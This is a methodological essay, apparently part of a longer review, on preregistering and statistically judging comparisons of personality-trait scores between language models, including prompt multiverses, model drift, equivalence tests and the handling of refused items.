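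A better safeguard is to keep the pilot separate from the comparison. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers using models for annotation treat prompt revision as tuning and test the final prompt on separate data. In a trait study, researchers can develop their prompts on models outside the comparison and check only for refusals and format errors. If they must pilot on A or B, they can use Vaccaro's staged option and register the rule for changing the prompt before they start. Fedorinina and colleagues, who kept the prompt with the fewest refusals, could have registered that rule in advance.

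Critics can object that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro concedes this and suggests registering a whole multiverse instead. This should be the normal practice for comparing models, because registering one prompt in advance does not make its result more general.

Preregistration need not discourage exploration, because researchers can still report anything unexpected as long as they label it exploratory. To confirm an unexpected difference, however, they need new items and new specifications, because rerunning the old ones would show only that the result is repeatable.

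Vaccaro disagrees with some machine-learning researchers who think open code is enough because anyone can re-run the experiment. Vaccaro argues that published code reproduces only the final version of the experiment and omits the prompts tried before it. Reviewers also rarely have the time or money to search for alternatives. This argument is convincing for a study with one specification. Preregistration has less to prevent when a team publishes a broad multiverse with all its raw answers, but readers still cannot tell whether the team chose the trait, the pair of models or the summary after seeing the results.

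### Registering a whole multiverse

To register a multiverse, a researcher lists the options for each choice, the combinations to exclude and the reasons for treating the rest as equivalent. If there are too many combinations to run, the researcher also specifies how to sample them. Taking the random seed from a public event after registration, such as a lottery draw, prevents the researcher from picking a favourable sample.

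The plan must also specify how to turn the results into a conclusion. Vaccaro mentions that they could be combined in a specification curve, a pooled estimate or a worst-case summary. In the invented example with eight specifications, the average d is 0.30 and the lowest is −0.05. The claim that A scores higher would pass a rule based on the average but fail one that requires every specification to favour A. A registration that lists all the prompts but omits this rule leaves the most important choice open. A researcher can equally well register an estimate and its margin of error instead of a significance test.

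Before registering a study, researchers benefit from running their analysis code on made-up answers, including refusals and malformed replies. They can then find gaps in the plan before they have real results to favour.

### A specimen registration

The example below uses the claim that model A scores higher than model B on agreeableness. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify them.

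| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | As default assistants in English, A scores higher than B on agreeableness, averaged over the specifications below. |
| Models | Exact dated versions of A and B, through the developers' programming interfaces, with default temperature and reasoning settings. |
| Items | The 30 attached agreeableness items, 15 forward-keyed and 15 reverse-keyed. |
| Specifications | 144 combinations: three item wordings, three instructions, numerals or letters, either end of the scale first, no system prompt or a neutral one, and single items or the whole inventory in one request. |
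| Sample | 20 specifications at random for each order of the scale, using the first national lottery draw after registration as the seed. |
| Runs | Five per item, model and specification, or 12,000 answers in total. Whole-inventory requests use a new item order each time. |
| Unusable answers | The team resends a request at most twice, then keeps the usable answers from the last attempt. It drops an item for both models if either gives fewer than three usable answers. |
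| Failed specifications | A specification that loses more than six items counts as failed, and the report lists it. If more than eight of the 40 fail, the team draws no conclusion. |
| Score | The mean of the forward-keyed items and the mean of the reverse-keyed items after reversal, averaged with equal weight. |
| Decision | The claim holds if the 95% interval for the average d lies entirely above 0.2, the smallest difference the team considers worth reporting. The interval comes from resampling both items and specifications. |
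| Pilot history | The team tried four instructions on model C, which is not in the study, and dropped one because C often replied without a number. It has not run these items on A or B. |
| Also reported | d for every specification, each order of the scale and each keying, and the number of first refusals. |
| Exploratory | Any result for other traits, languages or roles. |
| Sharing | All prompts, raw answers and code. |

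If the team later has to depart from the plan, it can do so by reporting the change and the reason for it. For example, it could drop a specification because one model's interface failed for a day, but dropping one because d was negative would defeat the purpose of the registration.

### If a provider changes the model midway

The system behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, point out that commercial developers are not obliged to disclose changes publicly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe research by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling that repeated the same labelling tasks on the same models over several months. The results varied enough to affect statistical significance, although a locally installed Llama model varied less than human coders did. *Personality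 testing of large language models* also reported limited stability over time in trait scores.

The specimen therefore needs a procedure for changes:

1. The team runs A and B under each specification within the same hour, in random order, so that a change cannot fall between the two halves of many comparisons.
2. Each day it also gives both models the 30 items five times under a fixed check specification that is not among the 40.
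3. A script compares each model's check score with its score on the first day and reports only whether the gap exceeds 0.15 points. The team sees no trait scores.
4. If the gap exceeds that limit, the version identifier changes or the provider announces an update, the team stops.
5. If the old version is still available, the team finishes the study on it. Otherwise it runs all 40 specifications again on both models, using the new version of the one that changed, and publishes the incomplete data separately.

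The limit in the third step has to allow for ordinary noise. If single answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean of 150 answers has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two days' means has a standard error of about 0.05. A limit of 0.15 would then give a false alarm in roughly one comparison in a thousand. The check can still miss small changes, or changes that affect only other prompts. The fifth step matters most for the conclusion because it stops the team from choosing between the old and new results after seeing both.

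Researchers can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. Their registration should identify the exact file and any rounding of its numbers to save memory. But a study of commercial assistants can't use an open model instead, because the assistants are its subject. Anyone who repeats such a study later can apply Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's proposed standard, which counts a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, since even an unchanged model can't be expected to give identical answers.

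### Reporting checklists

Disclosure also matters for studies without preregistration. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting the exact models, dates of calls, mode of access, settings and prompts, ideally in the main text. It also recommends stating early in the paper what the researchers are trying to infer, which for a trait study means saying whether the claim concerns the default assistant or the model in all its uses.

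Feuerriegel and colleagues developed the GUIDE-LLM checklist by polling experts in two rounds. They started with 29 candidate items, and 14 won the required two-thirds majority among the 80 experts in the final vote. The checklist also covers studies of language models themselves. The experts unanimously supported reporting the exact model version and date of access, and nearly all supported reporting exact prompts. According to the checklist's notes, researchers who refined their prompts should also explain how, and whether they did so in response to interim results, which is similar to Vaccaro's pilot history.

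Feuerriegel and colleagues preregistered their procedure for developing the checklist and disclosed a deviation from it. They added 12 experts in the second round to broaden the panel geographically.

A trait study could satisfy all 14 items with a single prompt. Only 49% of the experts voted to include comparisons with other models or methods, and 36% voted to include the reasons for the prompt design, so both became optional. Several experts said informally that they had dropped items to keep the list short and widely applicable, not because they thought them unimportant. The list also omits preregistration, although Feuerriegel and colleagues write that the flexibility of this research may make it necessary.

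Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard for research with language models. They object that papers do not disclose their choice of model, persona, framing, system register, temperature and number of worked examples. Trait studies also need to disclose the extraction method, the keying of the items and the treatment of refusals, since these too can change which model scores higher.

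## When a difference between two models survives

Even when a paper discloses every value of d, readers need a decision rule to judge whether model A scores higher than model B. The specimen registration contained one, but another team could have registered a different rule that gives the opposite answer on the same data.

### Five rules applied to one set of results

The table applies five rules to the invented example, in which eight specifications gave values of d from −0.05 to 0.65. The smallest difference of interest is 0.2, as in the specimen. The last column gives the results if the researcher never runs the reversed option order, leaving only the d values 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65.

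| Rule | Claim it supports | All eight | Normal order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| d is positive in every specification | A scores higher whichever of these procedures one uses | fails, 7 of 8 | passes, 4 of 4 |
| d exceeds 0.2 in at least 80% of specifications | A's lead is usually big enough to matter | fails, 5 of 8 | passes, 4 of 4 |
| The 95% interval for the average d lies above zero | A scores higher on average over procedures like these | passes, 0.10 to 0.50 | passes, 0.29 to 0.71 |
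| The lowest d exceeds 0.2 | A leads by at least 0.2 in the worst case | fails, −0.05 | passes, 0.35 |
| The average d exceeds 0.2 at each level of every choice | A's lead does not depend on any one choice | fails, 0.50 in normal order and 0.10 in reversed | passes, lowest average 0.40 |

The difference passes one of the five rules when the analysis includes all eight specifications, and all five when it omits the reversed order, although the models are the same. The rules cover only the choices that the researcher included.

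Requiring the same sign in every specification even favors teams that run fewer of them. Suppose d varies normally across specifications with the mean and spread of the example. A team that runs three random specifications will find A ahead in all of them about 70% of the time. The chance falls to 39% with eight specifications and to 1% with 40.

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, trace worst-case rules to extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in 1983 and which uses only the smallest and largest estimates. The "possibilistic" reading of a multiverse that Rohrer and colleagues describe provides a good argument for such a rule. On this reading, any result that occurs under a justified specification remains a possible answer, however rare it is, so the seven positive values don't rule out the −0.05. But this holds only if every specification is justified. Otherwise,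 one bad prompt can lead researchers to reject a sound result. Linde and colleagues recount a similar dispute in political science. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, and the estimates became more stable once most of those were removed.

Of the five rules, reporting results by level is the most informative when it fails, because it shows which choice is responsible. *IPMAN* proposes a plot based on the same idea, a decision tree pruned to the most important choices. In the example, the tree would split first on option order.

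### Which uncertainty the interval covers

The interval from 0.10 to 0.50 treats the eight specifications as a random sample, so it also applies to procedures that nobody ran. If the eight are the complete list of interest, their average is exactly 0.30, because the example has no run noise and no specifications were sampled. The first reading can suit wordings, which are a sample, and the second can suit option orders, which are a fixed list. It is a mistake to compute the narrow interval for a fixed list and then claim that the result holds for procedures outside it.

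The items are a sample on both readings. The ten item differences given earlier for the joint test have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the 95% interval for the average d runs from −0.01 to 0.61. The example therefore also fails the third rule once the researcher accounts for the sampling of items.

Reporting the share of specifications above a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. If the difference exceeds 0.2 in five of eight randomly drawn specifications, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all reasonable specifications is 24% to 91%. With 25 of 40, it is still 46% to 77%.

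### Significant everywhere or significant somewhere

Some researchers will want A to have a significant lead in every specification. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) attributes to Berger in 1982. The null hypothesis is that A does not lead in at least one specification. The researcher tests each specification at the 5% level and claims that A leads in every specification only if all the tests are significant.

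The claim that A leads in every specification needs no correction for the number of tests if every test must be significant at the 5% level. If the claim is false, A does not lead in at least one specification, and the researcher can wrongly accept the claim only if the test of that specification gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. But requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If A leads in all eight specifications and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all eight succeed is 17% when their errors are independent. The chance is higher when the tests share items, but never above 80%.

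By contrast, a significant result on the joint test described earlier means only that A and B differ in at least one specification. A researcher could describe either test's result as "the difference was significant across specifications", so readers need to know which test the researcher ran.

### Justifying a smallest difference of interest

On a ten-item scale, a difference of 0.2 is two points in the total, for instance one step higher on two of the items. That doesn't show that the difference matters. The best justification would come from behaviour, such as the smallest gap in agreeableness scores at which users notice that one assistant is warmer than the other. Nobody can supply that figure while self-descriptions track behaviour as poorly as they do now. For now, a researcher can run a pilot on models outside the comparison to measure how much harmless changes in wording typically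 move d. A difference smaller than that is not worth reporting. The registration should state that this threshold reflects what the instrument can resolve, not how large a difference must be to matter.

Many studies set their margin by convention. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions written by models with real ones, uses 0.2 standard deviations because smaller differences conventionally count as trivial, and adds that a margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. Researchers studying traits may be tempted to use the human standard deviation, which is about 0.7 to 0.9 points on the Big Five and would give a margin of 0.14 to 0.18 points.

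Human norms are a weak basis for judging whether a difference between two models is large enough to matter. A point on a human scale has meaning because decades of research have tied it to things people do, and no comparable research exists for models. The human standard deviation also reflects how much people vary, which has no bearing on how large a difference between models must be to matter. Shao and colleagues compared their models with 603,322 people who had taken the same 50-item inventory, but they use the comparison only as a descriptive benchmark and don't assume that scores mean the same thing in both groups.

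Dividing a difference by the variation between a model's own runs is worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning and tool use, obtained standardized differences above 30 this way because its three runs were nearly identical, which made the denominator close to zero. It warns readers not to interpret these values as ordinary effect sizes. A trait study near temperature zero would have the same problem, so the smallest difference should be stated in scale points.

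The equivalence margin should also be in the registration. *PRISM* (2026), which concerns models that call software tools, reports an equivalence check with a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. *PRISM* states that the margin was neither prespecified nor shown to be negligible. That is the right way to handle a late choice, but the check can only be exploratory.

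Even a well-justified margin is partly arbitrary, and reporting the results for nearby margins takes almost no extra work. In the example, six of the eight values exceed 0.1, five exceed 0.2 and four exceed 0.3. The choice of margin can matter a good deal. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts reanalysed the data behind 100 published claims about people. The new effect size lay within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of reanalyses, and within 0.20 in 57%.

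### Showing that two models do not differ

A non-significant d does not show that two models are alike, since a short questionnaire can miss a large difference. An equivalence test instead takes a non-negligible difference as the null hypothesis. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that d is 0.2 or more and one of the hypothesis that d is −0.2 or less. A researcher who rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, can call the difference negligible.

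A difference can be real but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean. A paired test detected a gap between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 percentage points, well inside the 10-point margin.

For traits, the obstacle is having too few items. With ten items that vary as in the example, the 90% interval extends 0.25 either side of the estimate, so it can't fit between −0.2 and 0.2, and a ten-item scale can't establish equivalence even if d comes out at exactly zero. If the models really are equal, the chance of establishing equivalence is roughly 28% with 20 items, 61% with 30 and 95% with 60. *AltRA-Test* (2026) also found that many items were needed in simulations of models that replace human annotators. When model and humans were equally accurate, its equivalence test passed in 7% of runs with 100 items and 52%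 with 300.

A researcher with a short scale can still report something useful. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computations, turns the procedure around and gives the tightest margin that the data support. For a large sample it is

tightest margin = |average d| + 1.645 × standard error

If d averages 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, the data rule out differences larger than about 0.10 in either direction. Readers can compare that limit with whatever difference they care about.

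To claim that two models don't differ, researchers have to show equivalence separately in each option order, because opposite differences can average to zero. If d is 0.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, the average is zero even though the models differ in both.

### Many pairs and many traits

Testing each of the 75 comparisons among six models on five traits at the 5% level would produce three or four false claims on average if no real differences existed. Dividing the threshold by 75 prevents this, but then no comparison could pass, because the threshold would be 0.0007 and the sign-flipping test on ten items can't produce a p-value below 0.002.

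The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher sorts the 75 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position × 0.05/75, and accepts every comparison up to that point. The threshold is 0.002 for the third smallest p-value and about 0.0067 for the tenth. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those the study makes.

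The original guarantee assumes independent tests, and a later result extends it to some forms of positive dependence. Comparisons of A with B and A with C share a model, so neither assumption is safe. The e-values of Rognon-Vael and Rossell avoid this problem. A simpler solution is to register two or three comparisons as the main ones and label the rest exploratory. None of this applies to the specifications within one comparison if the rule combines their results into a single verdict.

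### Gaps that shrink and gaps that reverse

If A leads by 0.50 in one option order and by 0.10 in the other, the claim that A scores higher is weaker. If A leads by 0.50 in one and trails by 0.50 in the other, the claim is wrong as a general statement. Counting how often A leads is a poor way to distinguish a weakened claim from a wrong one, because it treats a lead of 0.01 as a success and a deficit of 0.01 as a failure.

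Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, developed a test for reversal. Their study is about evaluation, not traits. Six models graded the results of 55 programming tasks in eight languages, for 7,920 runs in total. Two models show a rank reversal if there are two languages, a and b, for which

d(a) × d(b) < 0

In Mahmood and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored on average 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 100. To test for such reversals, they took the two languages with the largest gaps in opposite directions for each pair of models and ran a one-sided test in each. They counted a reversal only if both tests were significant (an intersection-union test). After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the 15 pairs, seven showed a reversal.

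The p-values are somewhat too small, because the same data were used to choose the two languages and to test them. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by eight, since any of the eight languages could have had the largest gap on either side. Five of the seven reversals would still be significant after this correction, including the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. So some reversals are real, but probably fewer than seven.

 

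In a trait study, the direction of the scale is a better choice to test first than language, because both versions of the scale have the same content, while translation may change the question. It also makes sense to require more than a change of sign before calling a difference reversed. In the invented example, the extreme differences of 0.65 and −0.05 have a negative product (−0.03), but a deficit of 0.05 is too small to matter. If a reversal has to exceed 0.2 in both directions, the example shows a gap that shrinks. The old extraversion scores from Gupta and colleagues show a true reversal, with d at 0.41 under one prompt and −1.62 under another.

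Mahmood and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts each model's estimated interaction with each language. The corrected order of the models is necessarily the same in all eight languages, because the correction removes the interactions that made the orders differ. They recommend it only when the goal is one ranking for all languages. In the invented example, it would remove the most important finding by replacing 0.50 and 0.10 with 0.30 and 0.30.

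### Rankings of many models

Early work on this problem concerned benchmark performance. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, now long superseded, on 39 tasks and called for evaluation with many prompts. They compared rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. In 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases gave rankings with a negative τ. This is only weak evidence that rankings are unstable in general, because each task had around 200 paraphrases and so about 20,000 pairs. One of their examples shows how wording and model can interact. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

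Unstable scores don't always produce unstable rankings. In another study of evaluation, Subasic and colleagues had a model grade the output of four other models under five wordings of the grading instructions. For open-ended dialogue, the scores varied considerably with the wording, yet on one dataset the ranking was identical under all five. For factual answers, the scores agreed better, but the rank correlation τ averaged only 0.18, and models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. One model ranged from first place to fourth. A ranking doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, but if models have nearly equal scores, even a tiny shift in one of them can change their order.

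A study of many models should therefore report d for each pair and rank only the pairs that pass its rule. The result is usually a partial order. In the data from Mahmood and colleagues, no complete ranking held across the eight languages, but eight of the 15 pairs never changed order. Gemini gave higher scores than four of the other models in every language, and Qwen gave lower scores than all five others.

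### Nine models, two languages, five runs

Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence that differences between current models persist. They tested two Claude models, two GPT models, two Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2 on seven instruments with a total of 157 items. The instruments cover the Big Five, moral attitudes, thinking style, social dominance and sadistic impulses. Each model completed all the instruments five times in Chinese and five times in English.

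The models differed on 19 of the 20 traits and attitudes after correction for multiple tests. The largest differences were in dominance, opposition to equality, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Kimi-K2 stood out for its dominance scores, while the two Claude models were nearly indistinguishable. These tests use repeated runs as the unit of analysis, so they show only that the differences repeat under one prompt.

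The identification test is more demanding. The 81–83% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from classifiers trained on four of the five runs and then used to identify the model behind each questionnaire in the fifth. Shao and colleagues also trained classifiers in one language and tested them in the other. The best accuracy was 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English. Some pattern in each model's answers evidently survives translation, which changes the questionnaire more than most rewordings do.

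Recognising a model does not show that it has a trait. The study's classifiers used individual items, and a model can have a recognisable pattern of item answers, like the word-specific reactions that Kriegmair and Wulff found, without scoring higher or lower on any trait. Even classifiers that saw only which items a model had left unanswered identified it 67–78% of the time.

The check on wording was also mild. The main prompt tells the model that it is now completing the questionnaire, while the alternative asks it to please complete the questionnaire. The instruction to choose one option is also rephrased, but the prompts are otherwise almost identical. The main data come from April 2026 and the alternative data from late June, so changes to the models could have added to the effect of wording or hidden part of it. Shao and colleagues used the second prompt only to measure sensitivity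 and did not test whether classifiers trained on one prompt could recognise models under the other. They also did not reverse the scale. The study makes it hard to maintain that all differences between models are noise, but it does not show which trait differences would pass the rules above.

### Unanswered items

In the study by Shao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no usable answer to 37.81% of the items, compared with 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The share also depended on language. For Kimi-K2, it was 34% in English and 6% in Chinese.

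These figures understate how often the models declined. The prompt told them to reply "N/A" when an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, but the researchers then repeated the item, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. If attempts are independent and a model declines an item with probability q each time, the item stays unanswered with probability q⁵. An item declined 80% of the time therefore still gets a score in about two cases out of three. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of 37.81% after five attempts is compatible with a first-attempt rate anywhere from 38% to 82%, depending on how refusals are spread over the items. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the range is 2% to 45%.

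Retries therefore change what a trait score describes. If a model usually refuses, a user who asks once would usually get a refusal, but the score is based on the occasional answer. A study of default behaviour should use the first attempt as its main result and retry only after failed connections or responses in an unreadable format. It should also count missing responses separately by cause. Fedorinina and colleagues found 53 missing responses for DeepSeek-R1, which mostly tried to answer but got the format wrong, and 17 for GPT-OSS-20B, which refused or asked for more information.

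Suppose A answers all ten items and scores 4.4, while B answers six, averaging 4.1, and declines four. If B's missing answers were all 5 after reverse-scoring, its score would be 4.46 and d would be −0.06. If they were all 1, d would be 1.54. These bounds are extreme, and there may be no hidden answer behind a refusal, but a claim about the full scale would still rest mostly on an assumption. The researcher can still compare the models on the six items that both answered, as long as they state which items the claim covers. If few items remain, the researcher should conclude that the questionnaire cannot be used to compare these two models.

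### A graded verdict

A single pass mark would make results easy to count, but the count would depend heavily on where the mark was set. In the project that Aczel and colleagues describe, 34% of the 100 claims were robust if every reanalyst had to support the original conclusion, and 80% were if more than half had to. Lowering the threshold from all to more than 80% raised the figure only to 39%, partly because most claims had five reanalysts, so more than 80% still meant all five. The individual reanalyses are more informative than any of these totals, because a pass mark groups together all those that didn't reach the original conclusion. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached it, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

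Four verdicts would preserve these distinctions. In the table, a choice is "fixed" if it has a short list of options, as option order, keying and extraction method do. The value 0.2 is a placeholder for the smallest difference the team registered.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Robust | The 95% interval for the average d lies beyond 0.2, in the same direction, at every level of every fixed choice. |
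| Conditional on a named choice | The interval lies beyond 0.2 at one level of that choice but not at another, and the two levels clearly differ. |
| Absent | The 90% interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 at every level of every fixed choice. |
| Undetermined | The results meet none of these conditions. |

Requiring the levels to differ prevents the common error of concluding that order matters because an interval just clears 0.2 in one order and just misses it in the other.

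In the invented example, the verdict depends on the number of items. With ten items, the interval in the normal order runs from 0.19 to 0.81, so even the larger lead is not established and the verdict is undetermined. With 60 items that vary to the same degree, the interval in the normal order would be 0.39 to 0.61, and the 90% interval in the reversed order would be 0.01 to 0.19. The verdict would then be conditional on option order, because A has a clear lead in the normal order and a negligible one in the reversed order. Under a pass mark, the difference would have failed with either number of items, and nobody would have known whether to write more items or study how reversing the scale affects the answers.

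Readers also differ in how widely they need a difference to hold. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that, with benchmarks, a model developer may care about performance across many prompts, while a company may care only about the best prompt for its product. A verdict that holds only under one condition can be enough for a company that will always use that condition.

A researcher whose result fails overall can search through the choices until the difference appears at some level of one of them, then call the result "conditional". With nine choices of two options each, there are 18 places to look. The registration should therefore name the choices that can support a conditional verdict, and anything else the team finds is exploratory until it is replicated on new items. An interval that starts at 0.19 also hardly differs from one that starts at 0.21, even if they fall in different categories, so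 researchers should always report the interval and the separate values of d with the verdict.
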